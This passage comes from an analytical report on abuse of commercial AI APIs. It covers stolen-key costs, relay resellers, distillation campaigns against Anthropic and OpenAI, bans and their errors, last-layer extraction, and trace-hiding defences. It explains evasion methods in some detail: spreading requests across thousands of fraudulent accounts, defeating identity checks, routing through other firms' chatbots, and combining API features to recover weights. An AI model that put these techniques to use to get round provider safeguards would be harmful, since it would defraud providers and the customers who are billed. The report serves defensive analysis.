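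Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's actions against cybercrime, credits the seizure with cutting off the group's income and limiting its ability to misuse AI. The list reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for other cases, but only the court order and the seizure for Storm-2139. The lawsuit appears to have disrupted the business, but Microsoft has given no figures showing whether the same people, or their customers, moved to another service.

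### What one leaked key could cost

The loss from a stolen key depends mainly on how fast the thief can use it and how long it works. Without a spending cap:

Loss = tokens per minute × price per token × minutes until revocation

Brucato used this method to estimate a worst case of $46,080 a day. He assumed a thief used 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four cloud regions, at an average of $16 per million tokens. The prices and limits were those for Claude 2 in 2024, so the total is an illustration, not a current estimate.

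If the lease-advice firm leaks a key that works in only one region, at the same price and speed, a fast thief spends $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. A slow thief using 1% of that rate spends about $115 a day. The firm normally spends $50 a day. If the firm has a $200 daily cap that works without delay, and the fast thief starts before any of that day's allowance is used, the thief can spend the full $200.

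| Time until revocation | Fast thief, no cap | Fast thief, $200 daily cap | Slow thief, with or without the cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes | $80 | $80 | $1 |
| 1 hour | $480 | $200 | $5 |
| 1 day | $11,520 | $200 | $115 |
| 14 days | $161,280 | $2,800 | $1,613 |
| 30 days | $345,600 | $6,000 | $3,456 |

The cap reduces the 30-day loss by 98%. It also makes a fast theft hard to miss, because the thief uses up the allowance in 25 minutes and the firm's website then stops answering tenants. The firm would probably investigate on the first day. The interruption also harms the firm, and for a company whose product helps doctors or runs a call centre it could be worse than the bill. Even without a cap, a thief can cause a similar interruption by using up the account's rate limit.

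A monthly cap is less effective. If the firm set a monthly cap of $6,000, equivalent to $200 a day, the fast thief could spend it all in 12.5 hours. The firm might then have no service for the rest of the month unless it raised the cap. If a provider offers only monthly caps, the customer has to enforce any daily cap itself, perhaps through a gateway.

Neither cap stops the slow thief, who raises the firm's total spending to $165 a day. If the theft went unnoticed for a year, the thief's share would cost about $42,000, as much as the fast thief spends in less than four days. Demir and colleagues found working keys that had been public for a year on average, although nobody knows how many of them a thief had used. An alert for unusual rises in spending would help, since the slow thief more than triples the firm's daily spending. Morin advises companies to send such alerts to security staff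 as well as the finance department.

### Which defences help

Limiting what a key can do is less useful against LLMjacking than against many other thefts. Demir and colleagues found 119 GitHub keys that together gave access to 9,720 code repositories, and narrower permissions would have protected most of that code. But a thief who wants to run a model needs the same permission as the developer's product. The firm can still deny access to models it doesn't use and set a lower rate limit. Cutting the limit from 500,000 tokens a minute to 50,000 would reduce every figure for the uncapped fast thief by 90%.

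Restricting a key to a list of permitted network addresses offers more protection, but it would not have helped a developer whose page called the API directly from visitors' browsers, since visitors can connect from any address. Such a developer has to move the requests to a server first. Some organisations told the researchers that their exposed keys were safe because the keys could only read data, but several then learned that the keys had wider permissions.

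Regular rotation limits how long a leaked key works if nobody notices the leak. If all the exposed keys had expired after 90 days, few could have been public and working for a year. But attackers tested newly exposed systems within hours, so 90 days still gives them a long time to use a key. Rotation also doesn't fix the cause of the leak, so a build tool that copied the old key into a public file will copy the new one too.

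Automatic scanning can catch leaked keys sooner. GitHub and other code platforms search for secrets, and some cloud companies disable leaked keys or warn their owners. Amazon and Microsoft cloud keys remained exposed for less time than those of several other services. This may be partly due to such systems, although Demir and colleagues could not separate their effect from that of attentive developers. Many of the keys on live websites were added to the files during the build, so an earlier scan of the source code would have missed them. Demir and colleagues recommend that companies also scan the finished files and stop the release if they find a secret.

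Scanners work better when keys are easy to recognise. About 85% of the strings that looked like keys for the messaging service Telegram worked, compared with fewer than 0.1% for GitHub, whose pattern was much less specific. A provider can therefore make leaked keys easier to find by giving its keys a distinctive format. This also makes them easier for thieves to find, so the benefit depends on the provider's scanner finding them first.

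In theory, the case for short-lived credentials is the strongest. If the lease-advice firm used a token that expired after an hour, a copy on a web page would cost at most $480 in the example, however long it stayed there. But the attackers in Sysdig's first case had broken into the server itself, and someone who controls the server may be able to request new tokens. Demir and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes, as does Morin, but neither compares the losses of companies that use them with the losses of those that don't, so how much they reduce theft in practice is still unmeasured.

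### Who pays for stolen use

By default, the customer pays for unauthorised use of a key, and Brucato describes the owner of the cloud account as the one who is charged. A customer with a large unexpected bill can ask the provider to cancel it, but a clause like OpenAI's, which makes customers responsible for all use of their accounts, gives the provider a reason to refuse.

Microsoft's position is less clear. Its customer agreement makes customers responsible for their end users' violations, but a thief is not an end user in the ordinary sense. In the Storm-2139 complaint, Microsoft counts the value of the services the defendants obtained by fraud among its own losses, which suggests that customers had not already paid for all of them.

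There is a good argument for making the customer pay for stolen use, because only the customer can keep the key out of its web pages, but the provider chooses the defaults. The complaint describes keys as the default way to log in to most Azure services, and quotes Microsoft's advice to switch to Entra ID, its identity service, for "production workloads". Customers who keep the default take the greater risk, and a provider that can charge them for stolen use has less reason to change it.

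## Does banning accounts stop resellers and excluded users?

The owner of a stolen key can revoke it, and has a reason to, because they are billed for its use. Many of the accounts behind resellers have no such owner. Relays, which pass other people's requests through accounts they control, often get those accounts using false details or someone else's identity. Only the provider can close these accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic closed thousands during 2026, but resellers were still advertising publicly in November.

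### Who buys resold access

Most of the known trade serves China. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there, for what it calls national security reasons, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies that are more than half owned by firms based in countries it doesn't serve. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among the relays' customers. Many simply want a better coding tool. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code.

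Resellers operate fairly openly. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, an investigation by Feldman, Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao (2026), describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants spend their days selling access to Claude and ChatGPT. These sellers advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan, so customers don't need a foreign bank card.

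Relays also attract users because they are cheaper. Qian reports that they usually charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, and puts the discount at 70 to 90%.

Some buyers are criminals. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people who combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Rival AI laboratories, a fourth group, want answers in bulk to train their own models.

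A hobbyist who is banned from Claude may settle for a Chinese model, and an attacker can switch to an open one. But a laboratory that wants Claude's answers in particular can't get them from another model, and it has the money to keep trying to regain access.

### What the provider sees

The customer sends requests to the relay with a key that the relay issued. The relay picks one of its pooled accounts, forwards the request with that account's credentials and returns the answer. The provider sees only the relay, just as it sees only the lease-advice firm's server and not the tenants.

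Stanford's gateway and OpenRouter work in much the same way, but the provider knows who runs them and can ask them to deal with a particular user.

Few sellers run the whole business. According to Qian, some merchants register accounts in bulk and others supply phone numbers or payment cards. Relays buy from these merchants, and smaller shops resell the relays' access to individuals. If a provider shuts down one relay, a replacement can appear within hours because the merchants still have accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude.

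Relays can fund their discounts by collecting free trial credits, misusing student discounts, or splitting one flat-rate subscription among several customers. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards, although Qian could not establish how many. Willison (2026), a programmer summarising an investigation of the market by Matt Lenhard, adds that resellers send requests through other companies' poorly protected support chatbots. An honest developer then pays for the relay's traffic and appears to the provider as its source.

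The relay can also keep every prompt and answer. Chinese developers told Qian that some relays make their real profit by selling these logs, which other firms could use to train models. Qian could not confirm who buys them. If the developers are right, a rival laboratory could get training data without any accounts of its own by buying logs of thousands of ordinary programmers' work.

### Sixteen million exchanges, 667 at a time

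In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
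| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic said it was highly confident in all three attributions. Its post describes the evidence but doesn't include the underlying data or any response from the laboratories.

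A match with a named researcher would be strong evidence about the matching requests, but weaker evidence about the other requests on the same account. Anthropic describes a relay network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. The total of 16 million therefore depends on how well Anthropic separated the laboratories' requests from the others, and the post does not explain how it did so.

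The average is easy to work out:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 667 exchanges per account

Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted. If an account made its 667 exchanges over a month, it made about 22 a day. A programmer using an AI coding agent can exceed that in a morning, because the agent sends a new request each time it reads a file or runs a test.

The average also differed widely between Moonshot's accounts and the others. Anthropic mentions only "hundreds" of accounts for Moonshot, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. That leaves an average of fewer than 600 for each of the other accounts.

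A limit on each account's usage can't catch work spread over many accounts. If the provider had investigated every account with more than 1,000 exchanges a month, it might have found Moonshot's accounts and missed most of the rest. If it had lowered the threshold to 500, it would have had to investigate many ordinary programmers, and the relay could have spread the same work over twice as many accounts.

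A campaign to obtain the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models shows how thinly people can spread requests across accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July 2026. OpenAI eventually linked more than 15,000 accounts to the campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). At the campaign's peak on 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, an average of at most four each over the two days.

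Providers can find such campaigns by grouping accounts that share a payment card, a network or an unusual prompt, and then adding up each group's activity. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns with the same timing. Repetitive prompts were another sign.

Relays make this grouping harder by adding unrelated traffic. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign look less like one operation. Qian points out that bulk collection leaves a pattern because it is repetitive, but someone who splits one dangerous project into a few harmless-looking questions and sends each from a different account leaves very little to group. Account networks may therefore be easier to find when they are used to copy a model than when they are used to hide a single dangerous user.

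### The US government's advisory

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It alleges that Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three laboratories that Anthropic had accused took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting by late 2024.

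The agencies say the companies reached the models through the providers' own APIs, accounts at cloud companies that host the models, relays, and services that combine many models and strip out details about the user. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. When a provider blocked one route, automated systems moved the requests to another, according to CyberInsider's summary. Banning one kind of account therefore did little unless the other companies providing access also acted.

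The advisory recommends that providers look for subscriptions with far more use than their price would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company. It also recommends that model providers, cloud companies and aggregators compare their observations, and suggests subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers.

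Government agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacks, but parts of the advisory are careless. It says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 did not exist until later that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the dates would still be impossible. The list of models they say Moonshot used includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. These errors make the lists unreliable evidence of which company copied which models, but they don't refute the central accusation, which agrees with what Anthropic reported separately.

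The agencies add that the Chinese government "likely" knew, but their summary offers no evidence for this. Qian's account suggests that the government may tolerate the trade without directing it. Relays are technically illegal in China because AI services there have to register and pass a security assessment, but the authorities show little interest in closing the small ones.

### Counting relays

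The security company Team Cymru tried to measure the market by scanning the internet for relay servers. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays during one eight-day period, and that the total later grew to more than 80,000. These figures count relays, not accounts, customers or businesses. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the market grew sevenfold, because a longer search finds more servers even if the market stays the same size.

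One business may run many relays, and some relays may not sell anything. The software is free, and Qian describes Chinese developers who built private relays to avoid giving their prompts to a stranger. These developers still break Anthropic's rules, but they are not resellers.

The count probably misses other relays. All but 58 of the first 10,867 ran one of two programs by the same developer. An academic study of 17 resellers found that 11 had built their services on a different family of software, which Team Cymru's first scan seems to have mostly missed.

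The relays were on 457 hosting networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. If a provider persuaded the largest host to remove all its relays, nearly nine-tenths of the original number would remain. The developer's project page also listed 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen sold access through relays, and seven sold residential proxies, which send traffic through household connections so that it appears to come from someone's home.

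Team Cymru looked more closely at 304 relays hosted in the United States. Over eight days in August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong sent them about 14 terabytes of data. Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API and received about 1.4 gigabytes back. The researchers thought this could be large-scale automated querying, but they could not read the prompts, so they could not tell whether anyone was copying the model. The imbalance could also come from ordinary programming, because a coding agent typically resends the whole conversation, including the files it has read, with every request and gets back a few lines.

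### What the buyers receive

Requests sent to a relay don't always reach the model that the customer paid for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Real Money, Fake Models* after finding resellers' addresses in the code of published research. At two AI conferences in 2024, 21 of the 92 projects that called a commercial model used at least one unofficial reseller. The team then searched for the same addresses elsewhere and found 17 resellers and 187 papers that had used them.

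The researchers tested three popular resellers on eight models each, for 24 combinations. Qian and Tom's Hardware both write, incorrectly, that they audited all 17. For each combination, the researchers sent a set of questions designed to bring out differences between models and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed, and three more matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version. Two of the three resellers offered a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open Chinese model.

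The method seems reliable enough to support this. When the team tried it on six services it had set up itself, using known models, the test wrongly flagged an honest service in 3% of decisions. At that rate, 24 tests would produce about one false alarm, not eleven.

The study's most quoted result is harder to interpret. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API, but about 37% through the three resellers. All three appeared to be running Gemini 2.5 Flash in the identity test, and their scores were almost the same, so the result is not the proof of model swapping that news reports present it as. The resellers may have changed a setting or cut the answers short, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Even if the resellers used the right model, a patient who relied on the answers would be exposed to the same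 errors.

Some excluded users never reach the provider's model because the relay substitutes another. This complicates the case for bans, since the number of relays exaggerates how much control over access the providers have lost. A laboratory that buys answers from a relay may also be training on a weaker model's output. The advisory, as CyberInsider summarises it, describes quality checks that the Chinese companies used to detect degraded answers. The agencies had deliberate sabotage by providers in mind, but the same checks would presumably catch a dishonest relay.

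### What weekly bans achieve

OpenAI now bans between several thousand and several tens of thousands of accounts a week for coordinated copying. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026), as reported by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). The number rose sharply over the summer. OpenAI removes whole networks of related accounts together, and its stated aim is to reduce how much material copiers get and make copying slower and more expensive, according to the Chinese report *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026).

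That aim is more modest than stopping them, and more realistic. But the number of bans can't show whether OpenAI is achieving it. A rise in bans could mean that OpenAI has become better at finding fraudulent accounts, or that relays are opening more of them. A better measure would be how many requests an account completes before the ban, because a relay has to recover the cost of each account from those requests:

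Account cost per exchange = cost of obtaining one account ÷ exchanges before the ban

The table applies this to a campaign the size of the one Anthropic reported, first with its average of 667 exchanges per account and then with bans that arrive ten times sooner. The account prices are assumptions. The highest is close to what Qian reports for iris scans on an earlier black market for identities, which sold for under $30. The table leaves out what the relay pays for the requests.

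| Cost of one account | Per exchange, ban after 667 | Per exchange, ban after 67 | Accounts for 16 million exchanges, ban after 67 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 | 0.15 cents | 1.5 cents | $240,000 |
| $10 | 1.5 cents | 15 cents | $2.4 million |
| $30 | 4.5 cents | 45 cents | $7.2 million |

If a relay charges one cent for a request that costs five cents at official prices, even the slower bans would ruin its business at $10 per account. A laboratory could bear much higher costs because it wants to use the answers, not resell them at a profit. Still, $7.2 million is more than the $5.6 million that DeepSeek quoted for training V3, a figure the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the cost of data. Neither fast bans nor expensive accounts would do much alone, but together they might affect even a laboratory's plans.

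Identity checks are the main way to make accounts expensive. Qian reports that the market adapted to Anthropic's photo-ID and selfie checks, which began in April 2026, by using forged documents and deepfakes, and by recruiting people in lower-income countries to complete the check in person. The report rests partly on informal conversations, so it is better evidence that these methods exist than of how often they succeed. If recruitment is common, the checks are at least making accounts more expensive, because a relay has to find and pay a real person for each one. They also do harm outside the AI industry, since someone who sells the use of their face and passport for a few dollars may later find that a stranger has used them to open a bank account.

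So far, bans have interrupted distillation campaigns but not prevented new ones. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. In late June, four months after Anthropic published its account of the three campaigns, it accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" yet (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Anthropic may have become better at noticing such campaigns, but its earlier bans and publicity evidently didn't deter this one. The July campaign against OpenAI peaked about three weeks after it began.

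Bans help even less against cyberattackers, who already use cheap open models as well as resold access, so a ban may only change which of the two they choose. The UK agency found that the attacks it had seen were faster and cheaper but not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

Sharing information between companies seems more promising, because a campaign split among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google looks small to each of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both share technical signs of copying with other AI companies, and Anthropic also shares them with cloud companies and the authorities. Team Cymru sent its list of relay addresses to the affected providers. Such lists go out of date as relays move and are least useful against residential proxies, where blocking an address may cut off an uninvolved household.

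Shared suspicions can also be wrong. OpenAI judged that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the July campaign, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. If one company wrongly links a customer to a network and the others trust its judgment, the customer could lose access to every major provider in the same week.

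### Accounts banned by mistake

The signs of a relay also fit some honest customers. When a start-up's product becomes popular overnight, its new account goes straight to its limit. A university gateway sends many people's requests from one address. Students on the same course may submit nearly identical prompts just before a deadline. If a reseller finds that the lease-advice firm's chatbot will answer questions about anything, the firm's account will carry a relay's traffic without the firm's knowledge.

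The one error rate Anthropic has published is for its filters against attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. They wrongly stop fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to 日本時事新聞, and Anthropic charges customers for the requests it stops. OpenAI's November report gives no comparable rate. Anthropic's figure covers requests, not accounts. Wrongly banning an account does more harm, because a developer can usually resend a stopped request but can't run a product without the account.

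At OpenAI's current scale, even a low error rate would affect many people. If it banned 10,000 accounts a week and, for illustration, 1% of those bans were mistakes, 100 innocent customers would lose access each week, or about 5,200 a year. Banning whole networks of linked accounts at once could lower or raise the real error rate. A link to known offenders is good evidence against an account that looks harmless alone, but one misleading link, such as a shared office network, can get a whole group of unrelated customers banned.

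A mistaken ban also harms its target more than a correct one does, and a provider that counted only bans would miss the difference. A relay with 20,000 accounts that loses one has lost 0.005% of its supply and probably has a spare, but the lease-advice firm has only one account, so its website stops working that day.

Providers also correctly identify some excluded users who do no harm. A student in Shanghai who uses Claude for homework breaks the rules, and Anthropic is entitled to close the account. But closing it prevents no attack or copying, unless the relay was keeping the student's logs. Whether the closure counts as a success depends on whether the regional ban is meant to stop particular kinds of misuse or to deny the country the technology.

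Providers can reduce the damage to honest customers without giving up bans. The least disruptive step is to slow down a suspicious account while someone investigates it, which raises the relay's cost per exchange even before a ban. Approval in advance would help gateways. Since 20 November, OpenAI has required a review before anyone runs a service that connects third parties directly to its models, but developers who only build a model into their own app don't need one. If an approved gateway's traffic looks unusual, OpenAI can then take the record of its review into account.

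For everyone else, the most useful protection is a quick appeal to a human reviewer, which favours honest customers. The lease-advice firm can produce its company registration, invoices and a working website in an afternoon. A relay would have to do the same for thousands of invented customers, each with a different story.

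## How much of a model can be copied through its API?

After a ban, a copier's saved answers are useful only to the extent that another model can learn from them. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described training a small model on a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation, in 2015. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) traces the version that trains on whole written answers to Kim and Rush in 2016. AI companies distil their own models to make cheaper ones. The US agencies called distillation itself legitimate even in their September advisory, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

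### From prompts to a trained copy

Suppose a company wants a small model to answer questions about leases as well as a large model that it reaches through an API does. If the small model learns from the large model's answers, researchers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student.

The company starts by choosing prompts, because the student mostly learns what the teacher's answers cover. It writes thousands of questions about deposits, repairs and notice periods, sends them to the API and stores each question with its answer. It then throws out refusals, duplicates and mistakes. Mistakes are easy to find in programming, where a computer can run the code, and in mathematics, where the result may already be known. Lease advice has to be checked by a lawyer or another model. This difference may partly explain why the three laboratories that Anthropic accused in February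 concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, although Anthropic says they did so because these abilities most set Claude apart.

Finally, the company trains the student to continue each question as the teacher did, one token at a time. At each position, the student gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program calculates a loss, a number that falls as the student gives more probability to the teacher's token, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it:

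Text loss = −(1/N) × Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the teacher's answer, and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it. q is the student's probability for yₜ, log is the natural logarithm, and the sum Σ covers all N tokens in the stored answers.

If the company could see the teacher's probability for every possible next token, it could use a more informative loss:

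Full loss = −(1/N) × Σ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) × log q(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The teacher's probability is p, and the inner sum Σᵥ covers every token v in the vocabulary. In this form, the method requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

### What the text leaves out

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and the question is whether a landlord may keep a deposit.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability before training |
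|---|---:|---:|
| yes | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| sometimes | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| no | 0.1 | 0.3 |

An API that returns only text might send back the single word "yes". The text loss is then −log 0.5, or 0.69, and it falls to zero if the student becomes certain of "yes". The full loss is 1.02 and can't fall below 0.90, which it reaches only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Training on the single word therefore pushes the student towards false certainty, and the student gets no information that the teacher gave "sometimes" three times the probability of "no".

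The company can recover some of this by asking the same question repeatedly. If the API picks words according to the teacher's probabilities, the average text loss over many answers approaches the full loss. But there is a 35% chance that ten answers will not include a "no", and the company would need about 1,000 answers to estimate the probability of "yes" to within three percentage points. Repetition helps less with long answers because they soon diverge, so the company rarely sees the teacher choose a word after the same preceding text more than once.

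Real vocabularies are much larger, at about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4, so text alone omits nearly all the numbers the model computes for each word. This makes copying less efficient but doesn't prevent it. The student models in the experiments described below all trained on text.

### A strong model as a grader

A copier can also have the teacher score the student's answers, then use reinforcement learning to make the better ones more likely. Suppose the student writes four answers to the same question about a lease, and the teacher gives them 2, 4, 5 and 9 out of ten. The average is 5, so training makes the answer that scored 9 more likely and those that scored 2 and 4 less likely. The process then repeats with new answers.

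According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts sent Claude grading tasks with scoring rules, so that Claude supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. Copiers may also ask the teacher model for tasks instead of answers. A laboratory with tens of thousands of new problems and a way to check solutions can train its own model on them without seeing the teacher's solutions.

Hiding the teacher model's reasoning does little to prevent this kind of copying, because the copier needs only the grade. Honest customers also use models to grade essays or review support calls, so a single grading request isn't suspicious. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, explicitly forbid using its models to grade, rank or select training data for a substitute model.

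### The layer that leaked in 2024

None of these methods gives the copier the teacher's weights. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with the company's permission (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

A language model condenses its work on a text into a list of h numbers. The last layer, a table of weights called W, turns that list into a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

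scores = W × g

Here g is the list of h numbers, and h is much smaller than l. In the three-word example, each set of scores is a point in three-dimensional space. If g contained only two numbers, all those points would lie on one plane. An outsider who plotted enough of them would conclude that h was two. The tilt of the plane would also reveal W, except for the choice of axes within the plane. The same reasoning works in thousands of dimensions.

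The APIs didn't return all the scores, but the team worked them out by combining two features. One showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely.

| OpenAI model | Width (h) | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
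| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. Carlini and colleagues deleted the data they had taken and warned the affected providers before publishing. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests defenses such as removing the control over chosen tokens, adding noise to the scores, and refusing requests that use both features at once. The last would make the attack about ten times as expensive. The paper doesn't specify which changes each company made.

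The recovered layer is only a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open Meta model on which the team also tested the method, the last layer has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, which is about 2% of the model. In LLaMA 65B the share is 0.4%. The team saw no obvious way to extract more than one layer, because the calculations in the rest of the model are not simple multiplications. It also found no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. Nobody can run a model with only its last layer, so a rival would gain far more from the model's answers.

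### Why providers hide reasoning

Many recent models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, but providers usually show customers only a summary. OpenAI calls the full trace "protected reasoning" and describes it as the model's internal record of working through a task. The trace can contain failed attempts, checks and intermediate steps that the final answer leaves out, so a student model trained on it can learn how to solve problems as well as what a good answer looks like. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, lists copying this reasoning among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation.

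Summaries also protect customers and third parties. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) notes that summaries reportedly stop models from revealing memorised passwords and API keys. But when an honest developer's product gives a wrong answer, the developer can't read the full trace to see where the model went wrong.

If hiding reasoning prevents copying, a student trained without it should do much worse. The largest gaps are in small models. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compared students trained on full traces with students trained only on final answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a version of Meta's Llama with 3 billion parameters, or weights, scored 57.7% after training on full traces and 5.2% after training on final answers. On the harder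 MATH set, it scored 15.4% and 6.8%. A small Qwen model, from Alibaba, scored 74.9% with full traces and 6.1% with final answers on GSM8K, and 44.2% and 10.4% on MATH.

These gaps probably exaggerate what a provider gains by hiding reasoning. A student model trained only on final answers, such as "42", learns to state results without working them out. But commercial models usually explain their answers, so a copier still gets a worked solution even when the reasoning trace is hidden.

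Anthropic ran a more realistic comparison with its own Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software, and a student trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. The summaries were therefore still enough to produce a capable programming model.

### OpenAI's comparison of students

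OpenAI published a more detailed comparison in November. The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, and its tasks were programming and defensive security work. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the teacher's full reasoning traces and another copy on the summaries and final answers that customers see. It then trained both copies briefly with reinforcement learning.

OpenAI tested the students on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One of them, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in programs such as those used in web browsers. The table gives the percentage scores reported by 日本時事新聞. The budget is how much output a student may use for reasoning, and the largest was about 520,000 weighted tokens.

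| Test and stage | Budget | Summaries | Full traces | Advantage of full traces |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | Largest | 13.9 | 20.3 | 6.4 |
| ExploitBench, after | Largest | 26.2 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| ExploitBench, after | About 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 | −4.4 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | Largest | 1.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | Largest | 30.6 | 38.4 | 7.8 |

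The student trained on full traces did better on both tests with the largest budget, before and after reinforcement learning. It did worse on ExploitBench with the small budget, probably because it had learned to reason at length and used up the budget.

Reinforcement learning raised the SEC-bench Pro score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6%, a gain almost four times the remaining gap between it and the student trained on full traces. After reinforcement learning, the summary-trained student scored 73% as high as the full-trace student on ExploitBench and 80% as high on SEC-bench Pro.

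These percentages don't measure how much of the teacher model OpenAI copied. Measuring that would also require the score of the same student trained with reinforcement learning but without material from the teacher. 日本時事新聞 doesn't report that score, the student's name, or the number of training examples.

OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces limits how much ability a copier can gain, and that traces from permitted tasks can teach skills that apply to other tasks. The teacher's security tasks were defensive, but the students improved at exploiting flaws. The results support this conclusion for large budgets, though OpenAI plans further tests with other students and training methods.

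### When the gap disappears

Javaheri and colleagues question whether summaries give much protection. They argue that researchers usually test a defence too early, immediately after the student has learned from the teacher, whereas a serious competitor would continue training the student with reinforcement learning.

They first compared the two ways of training across several families of models and three sets of mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. They measured how often a student solved a problem on one attempt and how often it succeeded at least once in many attempts. Distillation improved the second measure more, because it taught the student a wider range of solutions. Reinforcement learning then made the student use the good solutions more reliably. On this account,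 the teacher's answers need not be perfect, as long as they bring harder problems within the student's reach.

The team then trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a teacher's full traces and another on substitute traces rebuilt from summaries and answers. The teacher was an open 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the team had the real traces for comparison. After distillation, the student trained on rebuilt traces scored lower. After reinforcement learning, the two students scored almost the same on the harder problem sets, Minerva and MATH500, and both scored higher than a student that had not been distilled from the teacher.

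The result was similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. Rebuilt traces from Gemini Flash 3.6 also improved the student, but the team had no full Gemini traces for comparison. The team disclosed the results to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which approved publication.

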